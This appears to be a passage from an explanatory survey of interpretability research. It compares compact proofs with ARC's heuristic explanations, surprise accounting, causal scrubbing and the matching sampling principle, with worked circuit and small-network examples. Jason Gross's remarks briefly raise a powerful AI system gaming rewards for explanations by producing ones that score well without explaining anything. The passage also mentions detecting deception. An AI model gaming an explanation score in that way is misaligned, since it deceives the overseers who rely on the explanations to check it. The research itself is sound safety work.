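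Of the three methods, only compact proofs reach conclusions that can't be overturned by a relation nobody has noticed. That guarantee takes extra work even when no such relation exists.

### ARC's argument that proof is too strict

ARC funded the compact proofs project, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's 2022 paper, gave it its initial support. When the results came out, ARC welcomed them as a springboard to something else. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. The argument runs as follows:

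1. A proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behaviour in question. Each one adds an error term, and the proof has to allow for its worst case.
2. To avoid the worst case, one would have to prove that the incidental interactions have no harmful structure. Proving a lack of structure is rarely possible. For example, the digits of π look random, and so do the outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions, but mathematicians considered a proof of either out of reach.
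3. Large networks are full of such interactions, so a proof short enough to be practical will have a very loose bound.

ARC proposes to assume a lack of structure instead of proving it, just as people can guess without a proof that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image-recognition network, they explained a curve-detecting neuron by its connections from an earlier curve-detecting neuron. A proof would have to rule out an "anti-curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal, but researchers assume there is none until somebody finds one. New evidence could overturn such a conclusion, and ARC hopes to make it robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

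The first premise follows from what a proof is, and the max-of-four results illustrate it. The second premise has to be that *short* proofs are missing, because a network with finitely many possible inputs always has a brute-force proof of its exact accuracy. The example of π makes this plausible but doesn't establish it for neural networks. The argument also assumes the network is fixed, so its conclusion might not hold if someone could retrain the network to remove its noise.

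ARC has not shown that its alternative works on large networks, either. The models in *AlgZoo*, which ARC offers as a challenge for ambitious interpretability, have between 8 and 1,408 parameters.

### A heuristic estimate for the same task

ARC had an estimate to compare with the proofs. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) studied a network with the same architecture that finds the largest of ten different numbers, and estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it gives to the correct answer.

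Wu's method works forward through the network and approximates the distribution of each quantity with ten equally likely values. Apart from this rounding, some distributions follow exactly from the weights. Others require the presumption of independence. For example, the attention on the largest number depends on the scores of the other nine, which Wu treats as independent draws. Wu also treats the separate contributions to each output score as independent. The calculation takes about three seconds.

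For the fully trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true value was 0.99990. Because a nearly perfect network is an easy test, Wu also made estimates for 100 copies with random noise added to every weight. The estimates for these copies tracked the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average.

The closest comparison among the proofs is the cubic bound for networks that find the largest of ten numbers. The bound averaged 0.914, while the true accuracy was 0.9988. The tasks differ slightly, because those inputs can contain repeats and the score is ordinary accuracy. ARC points out that the heuristic estimate is much closer to the truth. But the bound is a minimum rather than an estimate, and a valid bound can never be too high, whereas Wu's estimates for the noisy networks usually were. Wu also had no way to apply the heuristic method to a single input, which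 ARC would need for anomaly detection.

### Why Gross keeps proof as the standard

Jason Gross, who led the compact proofs project, said in a 2025 interview with Filan (*Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*) that one reason for starting with proofs is that the theory is settled. Mathematicians know what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs, and they don't have to assume that separate procedures are independent.

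The other reason is that proofs are hard to game. If a powerful AI system is rewarded for producing explanations, it may find ones that score well without explaining anything. OpenAI had already used one language model to label the neurons of another, and Gross said it was hard to judge how far to trust the labels. A proof can be graded by its length and the tightness of its bound, and an AI system can't raise that grade with a false explanation.

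Gross also thinks that ordinary interpretability research mostly looks for the structure that produces a behaviour and spends too little time ruling out structure that would disrupt it. To explain how a person grows, he said, one must describe the processes of growth and also establish that nothing in the body acts like a poison, including poisons that kill in tiny doses. ARC would presume that there is no disruptive structure until someone found evidence of it.

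His view of what proofs can achieve in practice is closer to ARC's. The project began as an attempt to get guarantees, but these were so hard to obtain that it became a way of measuring explanations. For large models as companies now train them, he doesn't expect compact proofs that go much beyond running the model and merging a few nearly identical cases. He sees no fundamental obstacle if developers alter a model to make such proofs possible, for example by training it to suppress noise, but he expects this to be difficult, and worth doing only where the stakes are extremely high.

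Gross and colleagues suggest dealing with noise by relaxing worst-case proofs to "typical-case heuristic guarantees", and cite ARC's work. In the interview, Gross described a possible hybrid, with proofs for the structured parts of a network and heuristic or sampling-based estimates for the rest. He added that this was his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's. He also thought a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing.

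### Later proofs

Two follow-up studies tested whether failed proofs point to gaps in understanding. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine permutations. Each network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and outputs the result of applying one after the other. Researchers had already published two different explanations of such networks.

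The new study found structure that both had missed, and used it to build an idealised version of each network. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it on one input shows how far the correct answer leads on every input. The proof then bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half, and the average guaranteed accuracy was 50.4%. Many of the failures were networks that didn't fit the explanation. Among the 55 networks with no such mismatch, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

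One of the earlier explanations, based on sets of permutations called cosets, gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its proponents had supported it with experiments that altered the network's activations. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results still supported it. They concluded that such experiments can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it, and that the reverse is true of proofs. A tight bound is strong evidence that an explanation is right, while a loose one may only mean that someone turned a partly correct explanation into an overly pessimistic proof.

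Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analyzed an MLP layer, which the max-of-four networks lacked. Their network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer's 512 neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, as a sum of rectangles, one per neuron. This let them bound the layer's error without running it on every pair of inputs. In their main example, the bounds on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, and a bound below 1 carries some information. The actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05.

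These bounds cover the approximation inside the layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. They are loose because some rectangles overshoot the curve and others undershoot it, so the errors partly cancel. The researchers could see where the rectangles were, but they had no efficient way to calculate how much the errors cancel.

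## Surprise accounting compared with proof length

A compact proof gets two scores, its length and the tightness of its bound, and no rule settles how to weigh one against the other. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposed a single score in 2024, under the name surprise accounting. It measures how surprising a behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

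As in information theory, an event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a certain event carries none. The first term counts what had to turn out a particular way, without a reason already given, for the explanation to hold. The second measures how improbable the behaviour is to someone who knows only the explanation.

ARC compares the surprise of an explanation with proof length, and the surprise that remains given the explanation with tightness of bound. Both surprises are measured in bits, so they can be added, and the better of two explanations has the lower total. Proofs give only a trade-off curve, showing the best bound at each length. For a network that memorises facts, ARC considers a lookup table a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

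### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. In the top half, seven AND and OR gates combine the inputs in pairs until one value is left. The bottom half has the same layout and inputs, and a fifteenth gate combines the two results. NOT gates sit on some of the wires. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

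With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries 1 bit of surprise. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits, and a brute-force proof would also check 256 cases.

First, the final gate is an OR. This takes 1 bit to specify, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR of two random values is TRUE three times in four, so the total falls to 1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits.

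The next part of the explanation is a pattern in the NOT gates. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate make a fifteenth pair. Exactly one wire has a NOT in each of the eight pairs that carry the inputs, while both wires or neither have one in each of the other seven. Noticing this pattern adds 15 bits to the explanation, for a total of 16.

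The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree. At the first layer, paired wires always carry opposite values. If the two wires entering a gate agree, AND and OR give the same result, so the opposition survives. If they disagree, the result depends on the type of gate, and nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the types. Each layer therefore halves the correlation, from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The chance that both halves are FALSE drops from 0.25 to 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.21875, so the circuit should output TRUE with probability 0.78125. The total surprise is 16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits.

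In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. This takes 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half. The output is therefore "X or not X", which is always TRUE. The explanation is now a proof, and the total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The NOT pattern saves less than a tenth of a bit when it first appears, but the final saving of 84 bits depends on it. A search that kept only clearly useful steps could easily have discarded it.

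To decide when to stop looking, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC built this circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR. This fixes 23 choices that would otherwise be coin tosses, so someone drawing whole circuits at random would need about 2²³, or 8.4 million, draws to find one with this pattern. The 23 bits of explanation account for all of that selection, and the random choices in the top half need no explanation.

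The best explanation does not have to be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

### Proofs and scrubbing on the same circuit

Intermediate steps add almost nothing to what a proof can guarantee. If we know only that the final gate is an OR, we can guarantee that the output is TRUE on at least 1 of the 256 inputs, because both halves might be built entirely from ANDs and be TRUE on the same single input. Knowing the NOT pattern as well raises the guarantee to 2 inputs.

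| What someone has noticed | Surprise of explanation | Surprise given explanation | Total (bits) | Inputs guaranteed TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 1 |
| NOT pattern as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 2 |
| AND/OR pattern as well | 23 | 0 | 23 | 256 |

Causal scrubbing is also easy to work out by hand here. Take the hypothesis that the two halves are separate steps and that neither one's value matters. It permits running each half on its own random input. If the top half is TRUE on a fraction p of inputs, the bottom half is TRUE on the other 1 − p. With independent inputs, both halves are FALSE with probability p(1 − p), so the scrubbed circuit outputs TRUE with frequency

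1 − p(1 − p).

At p = 1/2 this is 0.75, as in the OR-gate argument, because both calculations treat the halves as unrelated. But if the top half consisted only of AND gates, it would be TRUE on 1 input in 256, and the scrubbed circuit would output TRUE 99.6% of the time. That looks like a nearly perfect score, even though the hypothesis misses the relation between the halves, which is the only one that matters.

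An even less informative hypothesis, "the output is constant", does better under causal scrubbing, which does not penalize vagueness. The hypothesis permits replacing the whole input, and the circuit still outputs TRUE every time, so it passes perfectly. In surprise accounting, the same hypothesis does not reduce the total surprise, because it does not explain why all 256 outputs are TRUE.

### What an argument costs

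The bit counts depend on the reference class, which ARC chose for convenience. Noticing the OR gate adds 1 bit only because ARC imagined drawing the circuit from a class in which every gate is AND or OR with equal probability. The same observation would add 2 bits if there were four equally likely types of gate, and 0.15 bits if nine gates in ten were ORs. ARC concedes that the choice is arbitrary and that this is an obstacle to formalising both heuristic explanations and surprise accounting. It would like to let explanations use other reference classes, or several at once, but has not said how to choose among them.

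ARC says surprise accounting has the same motivation as minimum description length but a different use. Minimum description length is a statistical rule for picking the model that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. Given the circuit's 256 input-output pairs, it would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting is meant to explain why the original circuit behaves as it does, so replacing that circuit with a simpler one doesn't help.

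A more awkward difficulty is that information can be hidden in the estimator. Suppose its only argument is a yes-or-no switch, where "yes" means "run the circuit on every input". Setting the switch takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise in the output, so the total is 1 bit instead of 23. The 23-bit total also leaves out some work, since it doesn't count the arithmetic that carried the correlations from layer to layer.

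How serious this is depends on what "surprise of the explanation" means. A tentative analysis from outside ARC distinguishes three readings:

- **Description length** is the number of bits needed to write the argument down.
- **Information gain** is how far the argument shifts the estimator's probabilities from their defaults.
- **Computing cost** is the work the estimator does once it has the argument.

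The first two agree on the Boolean circuit. By default, each of the four combinations of AND and OR in a pair of gates has probability 1/4. Once someone notices that the gates always differ, the two remaining combinations have probability 1/2 each. This is a gain of log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit per pair.

Surprise accounting and proof length give different results for the covariances that ARC's estimators track. Adding one covariance to the list increases the description length by the same amount, whatever the size of the covariance. But for two jointly normal quantities, the information gain is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. That is about 1.2 bits for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.007 bits for a correlation of 0.1.

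Information gain would also add a penalty that causal scrubbing lacks. If scrubbing is recast as a heuristic estimator, each path tied to a shared or real input would add log₂|D| bits to the penalty, where |D| is the size of the dataset. The hypothesis that everything matters now gets a perfect score with no penalty, but with 51 paths and 10,000 inputs its penalty would be 51 × 13.3 ≈ 678 bits.

On the Boolean circuit, though, this method gives a suspiciously good result. Making both halves share one random input takes log₂256 = 8 bits and makes the output TRUE every time. The total is therefore 8 bits, well below 23, even though the "explanation" doesn't include De Morgan's laws. The estimator found the relation by running both halves, and the total doesn't count that computation.

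Counting computation closes that loophole, because running the circuit on every input then adds heavily to the total whether the instruction is in the argument or in the estimator. But computation is measured in operations rather than bits, and no one has a principled way to convert between them. Without one, the measure again becomes two separate scores, as with proofs.

In ARC's example, the behaviour to be explained is known because someone has already checked all 256 inputs. For a real network, ARC would first use sampling to establish something weaker, such as that a bad output occurs less than once in a million inputs. It would then look for the best explanation of that fact and use it to estimate the true rate. In the example, the 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of why the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it implies that the real figure is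 100%.

### Competing with random sampling

ARC originally planned to search for explanations by minimising total surprise while the network trained. In 2025 it turned to a target that is easier to check. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an estimate deduced from a network's weights (a mechanistic estimate) can always do at least as well as one made by running the network on random inputs.

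In the first version of the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator G, and every particular network M of that type has an explanation π no longer than roughly the size of M itself. For any tolerance ε:

1. G takes about as long as running M on 1/ε² random inputs.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output, which is the error expected from averaging that many samples.
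3. G is mechanistic.

For a network that is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 samples typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. G would have to match that precision in about the same time, without assuming that inputs it hasn't checked resemble those it has. Suppose an uninformative explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G checks a hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and finds an output of 1 on each. G can then raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, whereas a sampler with the same hundred results would estimate 1.

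This version has a flaw much like the one-bit switch, since π could contain the answer. ARC addresses this by giving M a second input c, which acts as a randomly chosen question, and requiring G to match sampling on average over c. Since π has no room for all the answers, it has to describe structure that helps with most of them.

The principle also lets an explanation leave out details that are due to chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs depends on only the first 10, and happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 settings of those 10. The explanation should include the fact that only 10 inputs matter, but it doesn't need to account for the 49%, which is chance. G finds that figure by checking the settings. If there is time to check only 512, G treats the rest as evenly split and still does slightly better than sampling. A compact proof would have to use the worst case for the unchecked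 settings.

The principle doesn't define "mechanistic". One of its three conditions is informal, so it seems premature to use the principle itself as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, a possibility raised in a summary of the talk *Low probability estimation*.

So far the principle has done best on random networks, which have no learned structure to explain. The ARC paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies a refined form of cumulant propagation, ARC's method from 2022, to multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of stacked layers) with random weights. For a fixed depth and a suitably small error, this refined method's running time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor of the network's width.

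ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of its method sometimes matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would need, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

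The advantage is in arithmetic operations and often disappears in actual running time, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware. Performance also worsens with depth. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve these estimators, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Returning to ARC* goes beyond matching and conjectures that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with extra computation than the best empirical method does.

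### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

Even tiny trained networks are much harder. In practice, ARC judges estimates for the AlgZoo models by squared error against compute, and reserves surprise accounting for defining "full understanding". An estimate reaches full understanding if its total surprise is at most the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network.

The models ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 inputs. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. ARC's account of the surprise is as follows:

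| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 of them exceeds 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The mismatch in the last two regions produces the errors, at a rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹ ≈ 13,000. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, so it counts the network as fully understood. This is ARC's judgement, because nobody measured the optimisation separately.

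The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one by one doesn't scale. For a model with 32 parameters and 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched sampling this way and believes it more or less fully understands the model.

ARC hasn't managed either for a model with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out roughly what 5 of the model's 16 hidden neurons compute, including one that tracks the largest number seen before the latest one. The researchers used the same idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and reaches 99% accuracy. Many interpretability researchers would consider this real progress. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately. It would regard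 matching sampling on this model as a major research breakthrough.

### Deciding what to explain

Some facts that a network learns from real data have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that this creates a problem of capacity allocation, or how to divide limited explanatory effort among everything one might explain.

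Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A score that rewards deeper explanations could lead the search to try to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never used. The search might then run out of computation before it found anything relevant to deception. If the score instead allows unexplained regularities too easily, "the model behaves well when asked to" could count as one. Matolcsi saw no workable plan for a score that avoids both errors.

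ARC replied in 2026 that it no longer needs such a score. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m, where m is the computing budget. A single explanation, about as large as the network, describes the structure produced by training, and increasing m lets the estimator handle the endless unstructured details, as with the 1,024 settings above. A very specific question might need extra advice about as long as the question itself.

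ARC also stopped allowing brute facts about pure computation. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to beat a given opponent after losing its queen, ARC now thinks a mechanistic estimate of that figure should be more accurate than one from playing out a batch of games.

The reply removes one part of the problem but makes the rest more ambitious, because the explanation must now cover all of the network's learned structure. ARC accepts that it still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model, and proposes learning those that help predict the network's loss.

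The Alignment Research Center's current best guess is that an explanation should be a kind of compression, which reintroduces something close to description length. The explanation would describe a process that typically produces networks like the one being explained, and treat whatever the description leaves out as random. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, can reproduce the whole network. Running that program means repeating the training, so the explanation might also need longer programs that run faster.

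ARC knows that simple compression of the weights won't always work. A network might begin by scrambling its weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the scrambled values would then be the ones to compress. ARC hasn't found a non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands, and one of its researchers writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
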